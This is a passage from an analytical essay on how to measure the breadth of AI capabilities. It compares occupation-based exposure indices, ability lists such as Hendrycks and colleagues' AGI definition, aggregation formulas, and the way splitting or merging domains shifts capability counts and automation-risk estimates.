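
where sᵢ is the score of task i and tᵢ is its share of working time. Suppose workers in some occupation spend 40 per cent of their time on tasks that score 1, 30 per cent on tasks that score δ and 30 per cent on tasks that score 0. E is then 0.40 + 0.30δ. If δ is 0.5, E is 0.55. If δ is 0, E is 0.40. A researcher who counts everyone in occupations above 0.5 would include all of these workers in the first case and none in the second.

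Mouchel and colleagues did this for the whole US workforce. The figures are millions of workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5:

| δ | 2023 benchmark | New index, not fitted to Claude use | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The fitted index has 6.1 million fewer exposed workers than the benchmark when tasks in the middle exposure class are given the customary weight of 0.5, but 3.1 million more when they are given a weight of 0. GPT-4 put 41.4 per cent of tasks in the middle class, while the seven newer models put 12 to 24 per cent there. Six of the seven also put more tasks in the fully exposed class than GPT-4 did.

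Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine δ, because it depends on how much unrealised potential should count today. This seems right. Better forecasts of when the missing software will arrive would help, but someone would still have to decide how much a future ability is worth now. For a count of present competence, however, δ should be 0, because a system that needs software nobody has built cannot yet do the task.

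A task can be exposed to an AI system that isn't competent at it. A doctor might write reports in half the time because the system drafts them, even though it makes too many mistakes to be left alone. A system can also be competent at a task that isn't exposed.

Conversely, a model can be as good as a professional at a task that still doesn't count as exposed, as GDPval's figures illustrate. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the public tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5's work beat the professional's 39 per cent of the time, so a professional who tries it once, and does the whole task themselves if the attempt isn't good enough, finishes only 1.12 times faster. By the same arithmetic, a model that won half the time would cut the total time by about 22 per cent, and a model would have to win about 78 per cent of the time to halve it.

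The ratings are also judgements about written descriptions of tasks. None of the seven models attempted the work, and all of them are fairly small and had to estimate what larger systems could do. People had used Claude for 1,288 of the tasks in the data, but the fitted index classed 304 of those as having no exposure. Mouchel and colleagues explain that most of these 304 tasks include some writing, which AI can help with, but the slowest step is something else. So AI may still be useful for a task with a low exposure score, and a high score doesn't show that AI can do the task alone.

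### Weighting by workers, pay or time

O\*NET's occupations can be matched with official employment and wage figures, which academic subjects lack, so an evaluator can use these figures to weight occupations instead of weighting them equally. For example, suppose an economy has 60 cashiers who earn 30,000 dollars a year, 30 nurses who earn 80,000 and 10 lawyers who earn 150,000. The table shows the breadth share of a system that is competent in only one of the three occupations.

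| Competent only as | Equal weights | Weighted by employment | Weighted by total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 33% | 60% | 32% |
| Nurse | 33% | 30% | 42% |
| Lawyer | 33% | 10% | 26% |

Weighting by employment gives the share of workers whose occupation the system has mastered, which is useful to someone planning for unemployment. Weighting by total pay gives the share of all wages that goes to those occupations, which matters more to investors. Compared with employment weighting, it gives more weight to management and less to low-paid personal care. But low pay doesn't mean care work is easy for a machine, and wages are a poor guide to how much different domains of ability overlap.

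Working time is mainly useful for weighting tasks within an occupation. Mouchel and colleagues estimate it from workers' survey answers about how often they do each task. A flight attendant almost never evacuates an aircraft, so weighting by time would give evacuation close to no weight, although it is one of the main reasons for having trained attendants on board. Patwardhan and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging frequency with importance and relevance.

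Weights based on employment or total pay have a clear advantage over a plain count because they are less sensitive to how occupations are divided. If O\*NET divided accountants into two occupations, a system competent in both would gain an entry in the plain count. Its weighted share would stay the same, because the two occupations together would have the same workers and wages as before.

The drawback is that the weights change with the economy, and AI can change them. If a translation system became so good that companies stopped employing translators, translation would lose its weight and the system's measured breadth would fall.

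In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject both GDP shares and O\*NET as ways to choose domains. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that profit most from the best models, so their test covers 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 per cent when the test came out on 2 November 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra led by the end of the month but was weak at software engineering.

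This argument makes sense for tracking progress where customers will pay for it, but not for measuring generality. A list of the domains where AI is expected to be most valuable leaves out many domains where a narrow system would do poorly.

### Work that is not on the list

An occupational database covers paid work, but parents raise children and relatives look after the old and the sick mostly without pay. O\*NET includes paid versions of some of this work, such as childcare, so a count can capture part of the skill. Weights based on employment or total wages still exclude the unpaid work, however many hours people spend on it.

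Lists of occupations also omit work that no human does. Wang and colleagues built their lists from human occupations alone so that the habits of AI developers would not bias them, which is sensible for a comparison with the labour market. But no occupation consists of predicting the structures of millions of proteins, or of reading every message sent in a country on a given day. A system could become much more capable in such areas without its count changing.

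O\*NET also has no entry for criminals such as fraudsters or ransomware gangs, but many of the skills they need appear under lawful jobs. For example, one task of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own computers, is to identify weaknesses in security systems, and criminal hackers do much the same. A count based on occupations may therefore include the ability without showing whether the system would be any good at the crime.

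The database is also American. Mouchel and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other labour markets, and the same is true of any count that uses this list. An American accountant works with American tax law, and a system that has mastered it may be of little use to a firm in Brazil. The weights carry over even less well. Farming employs a far larger share of workers in India than in the United States, so a system that can do office work but cannot farm would have a smaller breadth share with Indian employment figures than with American ones.

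## What does a list of mental abilities show?

Some evaluators count mental abilities rather than exam subjects or occupations, because subjects and occupations differ from country to country, while people everywhere remember, reason, see and hear. Evaluators can take a list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They can also use existing tests, because almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory.

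The theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, and its evidence comes from about a century of factor analysis. Factor analysis uses many people's scores on many tests to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The analyst then explains each group by a single underlying dimension, called a factor, which can stand in for all the tests in that group.

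For example, people who are quick at tracing a path through a maze also tend to be good at rotating shapes in their heads, so the theory treats these as two narrow abilities within one broad ability, visual processing. The ten or so broad abilities also correlate with one another, which the theory explains with a general factor at the top. An evaluator who adopts the theory still has to choose a level, so the list could contain one ability, about ten, or more than seventy.

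### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose the middle level. Dan Hendrycks had also led the work on MMLU, and his new co-authors included Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, and Gary Marcus. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. A system can earn up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a total of 100 means AGI. Movement and touch are not on the list. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

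| Ability | One of the tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top mark in American Advanced Placement science exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition problems in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
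| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story after 48 hours of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech with background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Close the tabs in a browser window one by one | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

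If the pass mark is 5 points, GPT-4 is competent in two of the ten abilities and GPT-5 in five. If it is 10 points, GPT-4 is competent in none and GPT-5 in two.

Each ability is made up of smaller tests, which have their own pass marks and rules for combining results. In science, a top mark in one of physics, chemistry and biology earns 1 point, top marks in two earn 2, and top marks in all three still earn only 2. Visual perception has five tasks. A system gets 2 points if it is proficient at one of them and 4 if it is proficient at all five, so proficiency at four earns the same 2 points as proficiency at one. On the pattern puzzles, a system that scores below the median of human test-takers gets nothing, and one at or above their 90th percentile gets full marks.

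The ten abilities also differ slightly from the theory's own broad abilities. "Speed" combines three of them, including processing speed and reaction speed, and "general knowledge" draws on two. The content also has some national bias. The exams are American, the examples are all in English, and one question requires naming the president of the United States.

### The zero for memory storage

Both models scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage. These tests check whether a system retains what it has recently experienced, such as a phone number, the name that goes with a face, or a user's preference for the Oxford comma. The evaluator asks about it in a new session, after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and the system may not use external tools. A model that stops learning when its training ends cannot retain this information after a session closes.

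Users often get around this by putting everything relevant, such as all of a project's code, into every prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which strong working memory compensates for the missing storage. They object that it is expensive and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

The zero also depends on what counts as the system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, argues for testing the whole product, including any built-in tools. On that view, an assistant that saves notes to a file and reads them the next day might pass. But the paper acknowledges that tools can undermine a test. If a system is allowed to search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

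The figures are also old: in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. Scoring a new model takes some effort, because the scheme is a set of task descriptions that people grade by hand, and the pattern puzzles come from two private sets. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals.

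### What a plain average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for weighting the ten abilities equally: equal weights reward breadth, and nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which might justify giving it a higher weight, but the correlation need not hold for AI systems. The weights are equal only at the top level. For example, speech recognition, one part of auditory processing, is worth 4 points, as much as history and social science combined.

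As on MMLU, a plain average lets high scores offset low ones. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in memory storage would score 90, although Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the formula instead. He argues that a system's weakest parts limit what it can do, and that in people, too, extreme imbalance between abilities goes with impairment. He therefore uses generalized means, a family of averages with an adjustable setting p:

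M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in ability i and n is the number of abilities. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/sᵢ. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores) replaces it there. The lower p is, the less a high score can make up for a low one, and as p becomes very negative, the result approaches the lowest score.

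Suppose one system scores 90 in reasoning and 10 in memory, while another scores 50 in both. The first system's geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30, and its harmonic mean is 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18.

| Scores | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Fourati's overall measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7. He calculates GPT-5's plain average as 58, one point above the published total, so changing the formula alone lowers its score by 34 points.

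The 24 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how Fourati handles the zero for memory storage. Any list of scores that includes a zero has a geometric mean of zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with the equivalent of a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. A thousandth would give 31, and a billionth would give 8. With a thousandth, the overall measure would rise from 24 to about 29. The test results provide no basis for choosing one replacement value over another.

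The measure is also very sensitive to the first signs of progress. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent in memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its plain average would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that the 24 is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the ARC-AGI-2 results are shares of puzzles solved while the 24 is an average of ability scores, and there is no reason why they should agree. A puzzle test also doesn't measure whether a model can remember yesterday's conversation.

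A more basic problem with strict means is that some gaps matter much more than others. Someone born profoundly deaf could score zero in auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then absurdly put that person's general intelligence at zero. Being unable to store any new memories is far more disabling for most work, which is why the amnesia example is persuasive and a parallel example about hearing would not be. Fourati is right that an average of 57 can hide a serious gap, but a formula that treats all gaps alike can't identify the serious ones. An evaluator could instead set a minimum score for the few abilities that nearly every task needs, and openly defend each choice.

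A strict mean also becomes stricter as the list of abilities becomes more detailed. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's auditory score drops from 60 per cent to nearly zero. The model got full marks for transcribing speech but none for keeping a beat, judging music or telling similar sounds apart. Its reasoning score drops from 70 to 19 per cent because it failed one test, worth 1 point, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning.

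### Questions that draw on several abilities

Scoring by ability requires the evaluator to decide which ability each question tests, but many questions test more than one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and that recognising a picture takes knowledge as well as sight. They gave visual working memory more weight than textual working memory, partly because their reading tests already cover some of the latter.

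Annotated Demand Levels, a method Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this sorting. Each question gets a rating for how much of each ability it demands. The evaluator then compares the ratings with a system's results and defines the system's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Burden and colleagues define ability the same way in their study for the EU.

Suppose a system correctly answers 90 per cent of questions that demand level 2 knowledge, 65 per cent at level 3 and 35 per cent at level 4. Its success rate falls to 50 per cent about halfway between levels 3 and 4, so its knowledge ability is about 3.5. The questions have to be easy in other respects, or the evaluator could mistake a failure of reasoning for a lack of knowledge.

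The table below gives invented ratings for two questions. In one, the system has to read a long medical record and spot two drugs that should not be taken together. The other is a logic puzzle written in simple words.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands of the drug question | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Demands of the logic puzzle | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The system's ability | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

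The system will probably solve the puzzle but fail the drug question, which requires more knowledge than the system has. On a list of subjects, the failure would count against medicine. With a list of abilities, the evaluator can see that the system read the record and reasoned well enough but lacked knowledge of drugs. The question provides evidence about all three abilities, so nobody has to decide whether it belongs to knowledge or to reading.

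But people still have to choose the list of abilities. They have to decide whether knowledge is one scale or several, such as medicine, law and history, and the number of scales a system passes depends on that decision. The ratings are judgements too, so two raters who disagree about what makes a question hard can infer different abilities from the same answers.

### Other ways to divide the mind

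Google DeepMind researchers also listed ten abilities in March 2026, but not the same ten. Eight are basic "faculties" (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions), and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine those faculties. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and suppressing the wrong response.

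| | Hendrycks's ten abilities | DeepMind's ten faculties |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three entries | One entry |
| Sight and hearing | Two entries | Parts of perception |
| Factual knowledge | An entry of its own | Part of memory |
| Social understanding | Spread over several entries | An entry of its own |
| Attention | No entry of its own | An entry of its own |
| Speed | An entry of its own | Measured separately |

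Memory makes up 30 per cent of one list and would make up 10 per cent of the other if its entries had equal weight. The difference matters for a system like GPT-5, which earned only 8 of the 30 points for memory. The lists also treat speed differently, for a good reason. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* explains that speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, so it fits awkwardly in a list of mental faculties, even though a self-driving car must recognise hazards in time to be useful.

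The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) have nine scales. Two of them, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues leave such skills out, and DeepMind's list includes them only as motor control, one item under generation.

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 domains containing 91 narrower skills. It divides language into two domains, meaning and use in context. It also adds emotion, moral reasoning and cultural competence, because people use language models in situations that call for them. It arranges the domains in three layers, from basic functions such as attention to ones that combine several others, such as planning.

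All four lists are sensible attempts to cover the range of mental abilities, and each team had reasons for its choices. The number of entries therefore depends as much on the team's purposes as on the mind. DeepMind's researchers say they wanted a practical framework rather than the definitive account of cognition.

A longer list may also include abilities that nobody can test well. DeepMind's researchers found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, came with a public contest to build better tests. When Fang and colleagues sorted 15,934 research papers on language models by domain, 22.3 per cent dealt directly with the meaning of language and 21.3 per cent with reasoning, but six of the 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2 per cent.

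DeepMind's framework has no total score. It compares a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reports the percentage of them that the system outperforms in each faculty. One of its example profiles is a system above the human median in all ten faculties. If that profile were the pass mark for general intelligence, at least half of adults would fail, because no more than half can be above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would pass. The real share must be higher, since people who do well in one area tend to do well in others.

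### Do human divisions fit machines?

The main objection to all these lists is that their divisions are based on people's test results. Factor analysis groups two tests together because the same people do well on both, and the reasons may lie in human brains or schooling, which a machine does not share.

GPT-4, for example, got full marks for writing, which included whole essays, and none for letter-level tasks such as counting the r's in "raspberry". A person who can write a good essay can nearly always count letters, so an examiner testing people can skip the letter test. Language models take in text as chunks that often contain several letters, which helps to explain why GPT-4 scored so differently on the two skills. Fang and colleagues use the term "ability inversion" for this pattern, in which a model succeeds at tasks that people consider advanced but is unreliable at elementary ones.

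*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that decades of use with people have shown that examiners can give these tests consistently. They have not shown that a test measures the same property in a machine, or that a score means the same thing for two different kinds of system. For instance, recalling a short list of words strains human working memory, but a language model has the whole list in its prompt. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text.

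A related mistake is to infer human-like thinking from human-like results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. But Da Pelo and colleagues found that on one well-known decision task, other language models came close to Centaur's accuracy when given a description of how the task worked, without being trained on it. So accurate prediction is not good evidence that a model decides the way people do.

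The usual reply is that the lists describe what a system can do, not how it does it. DeepMind's researchers say this explicitly. A list of human abilities is the right checklist for judging whether a machine can match the range of the human mind, however the machine works internally. Fang and colleagues likewise use human psychology as a source of categories and hypotheses, and do not claim that language models have the same structure.

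The reply is a good one, but it has a drawback. When a person does well on a few reasoning tests, a psychologist can infer that the person will do well on others, because the scores of thousands of earlier test-takers support the inference. Unless researchers find similar patterns in AI scores, an evaluator can't make that inference about a machine and has to test each narrow ability separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues mostly do. The human-based list is also incomplete for machines. Some AI systems can perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and humans have no corresponding ability.

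Evidence from humans supports the choice of abilities on the list better than it supports how they are grouped. Essay writing and letter counting are both things educated adults can do, so both belong on the list. But in GPT-4, skill at one did not come with skill at the other, so an evaluator could just as reasonably count them as two domains.

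## How much does the count change when domains are merged or divided?

Dividing one domain into several can raise a system's breadth count while lowering its breadth share. Suppose a system needs at least 75 points out of 100 to pass a domain. It scores 90 in law, 80 in medicine and 75 in mathematics, where the mathematics score is the average of 95 in algebra, 90 in statistics and 40 in geometry. If mathematics counts as one domain, the system passes all three domains. If an evaluator divides mathematics into its three parts, the system fails geometry and passes the other four of the five domains, so its count rises from 3 to 4 and its share falls from 100% to 80%.

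The system passes 3 of 3 domains (100 per cent) if mathematics counts as one domain, but 4 of 5 (80 per cent) if algebra, statistics and geometry count separately.

The difference matters if a regulation applies only to general systems. If "general" means competent in at least four domains, the regulation covers this system only after the evaluator divides mathematics. If it means competent in at least 90 per cent of domains, the regulation covers the system only before the evaluator divides it.

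The evaluator could also divide law into five areas, such as contracts, torts and evidence. If the system passes all five and mathematics stays in three parts, its result rises from 4 of 5 (80 per cent) to 8 of 9 (89 per cent). If law had six parts and the system passed them all, the result would be 9 of 10, enough to meet the 90 per cent threshold even though the system's ability in law had not changed.

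These figures assume that a domain passes when the average of its parts reaches 75. Some evaluators would find this too generous to a system that can't do geometry, and would require every part to pass. Mathematics as a single domain then fails:

| Domains on the list | If the average must reach 75 | If every part must reach 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and mathematics | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
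| The same, with mathematics in three parts | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| The same, with law in five parts | 7 of 7 (100%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| The same, with both in parts | 8 of 9 (89%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |

Dividing mathematics lowers the share from 100 to 80 per cent under the averaging rule but raises it from 67 to 80 per cent under the stricter rule. Under the stricter rule, the system had received no credit for algebra and statistics because it failed geometry, and it receives that credit once the subjects are counted separately.

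### Results that hold for any list

Suppose a system passes C of n domains, and dividing one of them adds a entries to the list and p passes to the count. The new share is (C + p) / (n + a), which is higher than the old share exactly when

p/a > C/n

The share rises if the system passes the added entries at a higher rate than it passed the old list. Dividing mathematics adds two entries. Under the averaging rule, the division adds one pass, and 1/2 is less than the old share of 3/3, so the share falls. Under the stricter rule, it adds two passes, and 2/2 is more than the old share of 2/3, so the share rises.

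Dividing a passed domain into parts that all pass raises both the count and the share, unless the share is already 100 per cent. Dividing a failed domain into parts that all fail does not change the count but lowers the share, unless the share is already zero. When some parts pass and others fail, the result depends on the aggregation rule, as it did for mathematics.

Dividing domains can change the result almost without limit. Suppose the evaluator divides one of the five domains into 40 parts and leaves the other four as they are. If that domain is law and the system passes every part, the result is 43 of 44, or 98 per cent. If it is geometry and the system fails every part, the result for the same system is 4 of 44, or 9 per cent.

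Dividing a domain can lower the share of domains passed, but under both rules it never lowers the count. A set of scores can't average 75 unless at least one of them is 75 or more, so a passed domain always contains at least one passed part. Dividing the same list more finely can therefore move a system above a threshold of four domains or forty, but never back below it.

All this assumes the evaluator calculates a domain's result from the scores on its parts. Testing the whole domain directly can give a different answer, because a whole job may be harder than any of its steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. In the paper's economic model, an AI can carry out several steps in a row while a person checks only the final output,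 and the attempt succeeds only if every step does.

Suppose a data scientist's job has five steps, and a system succeeds at each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It completes all five in 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of attempts. If competence requires success in 75 per cent of attempts, the system is competent in 5 of 5 domains when each step counts as a domain, but in 0 of 1 when the whole job counts as a single domain. Someone who wants to know whether the system can do a data scientist's work needs the second count.

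### Tasks that O\*NET lists twice

The same problem occurs in O\*NET, one of the lists that *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) considers as a way for the European Union to count the "distinct tasks" of an AI system. The paper notes that O\*NET has separate tasks for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them. An economist who recommends a tax cut to a minister has advised the minister, so a system that can do one can presumably do the other, and it would get two passes for one skill.

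Uuk and colleagues propose that the tasks on a list should overlap as little as possible and be abstract enough to be meaningful but specific enough to apply. This good advice would merge "recommending" with "advising", but it still allows lists of very different lengths. Their candidates include O\*NET's roughly 19,500 task statements and its roughly 300 intermediate work activities, which describe much the same work. They also report a proposal to call a system general-purpose if it can do a broad range of tasks on an official list, for example ten or more. Ten is about 3 per cent of the shorter list and 0.05 per cent of the longer one.

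The lists also change over time. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, compared the 2018 version of O\*NET with the 1977 edition of its predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. They got 114,873 task entries from the dictionary and 20,024 from O\*NET. Much of this drop must come from how the two sources describe work, since American work did not become almost six times simpler in 41 years.

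Some of the old tasks became part of broader ones. One task in the dictionary was to read a work order to find out how precisely a tube had to be made and which electric coil to use in inspecting it. O\*NET covers this with the general task of reading work orders to determine the processes, materials and equipment needed. Other tasks were split. Fitting custom equipment to a car to change its appearance was one task in 1977. In 2018 it corresponds to two, one for finding out what the customer wants and one for assembling and installing the equipment. This split would add one to the count for a system that could do the whole job, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

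Even matching the entries takes judgement. When Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon removed capitals, punctuation, common words and word endings, then merged the statements that had become identical, the combined list shrank by 27 per cent, from 134,897 entries to 98,937. This still missed pairs such as "Counts bananas" and "Counts or weighs and bundles items", which they treat as the same activity. They used a language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, to find such matches, because treating every unmatched task as new or abolished would mistake changes in wording for changes in the work. Comparing a system's count on two versions of O\*NET raises the same problem.

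### When one task is enough

An evaluator who counts occupations instead of tasks merges about 20 tasks at a time, so the aggregation rule has a large effect on the count. Demirer and colleagues report figures for 872 American occupations under a very lenient rule that counts an occupation if at least one of its tasks qualifies. Human raters judged which tasks were exposed, and tasks that would need added software count in full. A task counts as executed if people used Claude for it in a set of conversations.

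| | Share of tasks | Share of occupations with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | 44% | 93% |
| Executed with AI | 13% | 64% |

Both columns describe the same tasks and ratings, so a headline writer could truthfully report either that AI affects 93 per cent of occupations or that it affects 44 per cent of tasks. Most readers would take the first to be a much bigger claim.

The gap also depends on how the executed tasks cluster. If they had been scattered at random, about 94 per cent of occupations would have had at least one, since an occupation with 20 tasks would rarely have none. Only 64 per cent do, because the executed tasks are concentrated in some occupations, such as computer programming, and absent from others. Merging therefore inflates a figure more when the passes are spread over many domains than when they are concentrated in a few.

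An averaging rule can classify an occupation differently from a rule that requires only one exposed task. Mouchel and colleagues mention that the 2023 benchmark gives general paediatricians an exposure of 48 per cent. All paediatricians therefore count as exposed under the one-task rule, but none do under a rule that requires an average above 50 per cent.

### From 47 per cent to 9 per cent

The best-known dispute of this kind began when *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put the figure at 9 per cent. Both estimates are older than today's language models, so neither shows what AI can do now, but the dispute is useful because researchers have tried to explain the gap.

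Frey and Osborne started with 70 occupations that machine learning experts had labelled as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on these labels, using nine features of each occupation that seemed hard to automate, such as manual dexterity and originality. The model then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. They counted everyone in an occupation as being at high risk if its probability was above 70 per cent.

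Arntz and colleagues kept the 70 per cent bar but gave each worker a separate probability of automation. They matched the occupational probabilities from the earlier work to an international survey in which people reported what they did in their own jobs, then estimated how the probabilities varied with those tasks and with other characteristics. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, had a 98 per cent probability as an occupation, but only 24 per cent of them did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which were hard to automate. For retail salespeople, the figures were 92 per cent and 4 per cent.

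Scoring workers individually instead of by occupation doesn't always lower the number at high risk. Suppose half the workers in an occupation have a probability of 90 per cent and half have 60 per cent. The average is 75 per cent, so all of them count as high-risk when scored by occupation, but only half do when scored individually. If the second half have a probability of 40 per cent instead, the average is 65 per cent, and scoring workers individually raises the number at high risk from none to half. The total fell in the American data because the first pattern was more common. Most occupations scored near the top or bottom of the scale, while most individual workers scored closer to the middle.

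The two estimates also differed in several other ways. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) held the rest of the method constant and found that taking account of the variation in tasks within occupations lowered the US figure from 38 to 9 per cent. That explains 29 points of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent. One possible cause of the other nine points is that the survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each worker had to be matched with several of the original 702 occupations.

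The choice of statistical model can matter even more. Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, asked 35 experts in machine learning and industry whether technology would take over a significant part of the typical tasks in common Austrian occupations within ten years. They fitted one model to yes-or-no labels for the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed, and another to the proportion of experts who said yes, which let them include the disputed occupations.

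| Model | Tasks assigned to each worker | Austrian workers at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | The worker's own | 45% |
| Proportion saying yes | Typical for the occupation | 20% |
| Proportion saying yes | The worker's own | 12% |

Using each worker's own tasks lowered the figure by 8 points, while changing the model and its labels lowered it by 33. A model that learns only from clear cases tends to give scores near 0 or 100 per cent, so more workers score above the threshold of 70. The disputed occupations move the scores towards the middle.

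Replying to their critics in *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) argued that variation within occupations probably played a minor role, since a taxi driver or a cashier does much the same job everywhere. They added that companies simplify work to suit new machines, as farms did when they bought tractors. They also objected that Arntz and colleagues had used sex, age, education and income to predict automation, so that a female taxi driver with a PhD would seem safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven for decades. This last objection is strong, because a car that can drive itself can replace either driver.

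The claim that workers in the same occupation do much the same job is harder to defend outside driving and cashier work. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from job advertisements for the UK Civil Service and had eight AI models rate how much of each task AI could do. Differences between tasks within the same role made up 65.3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Profession and grade together explained 4.0 per cent, and the remaining 31 per cent or so came from differences between roles in the same profession and grade.

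Some of that 65.3 per cent must be noise, since random errors in rating individual tasks look like real differences between tasks. Civil Service professions are also much broader than "taxi driver". Even so, a list with one entry for each profession and grade would hide nearly all the variation that Ledingham and colleagues measured.

The two attempts to isolate the effect of a finer unit put it at 29 percentage points in the United States and 8 in Austria. Either is big enough to change what a government would conclude about the future of work, but it would be wrong to quote the fall from 47 to 9 per cent as the effect of the finer unit alone.

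### Weights that follow the list

A panel of experts could weight the domains so that mathematics counted the same whether it had one entry or three, but the way a list is divided tends to influence the weights people give.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested how splitting attributes affects weights. Participants weighted value trees, which are diagrams that break a decision into objectives and the objectives into measurable attributes. Someone choosing a job might have pay as one objective, with salary and pension as its attributes. Every tree had three objectives, but the number of attributes ranged from three to six, so some objectives were described in more detail than others. The more detailed objectives received significantly more weight. Decision analysts call this splitting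 bias.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a plausible explanation, which is that people start by giving every item in a group the same weight, then adjust towards what they really think but stop too early. For example, an expert might believe that law, medicine and mathematics matter equally. If mathematics has three of the five entries, the expert starts by giving it 60 per cent of the weight. If the expert then adjusts only halfway towards their real view of 33 per cent, mathematics ends up with about 47 per cent.

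Judgements of probability show a similar effect, called partition dependence. In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported that people lean towards giving every listed outcome the same probability, so dividing an outcome into several tends to raise the total probability people give it.

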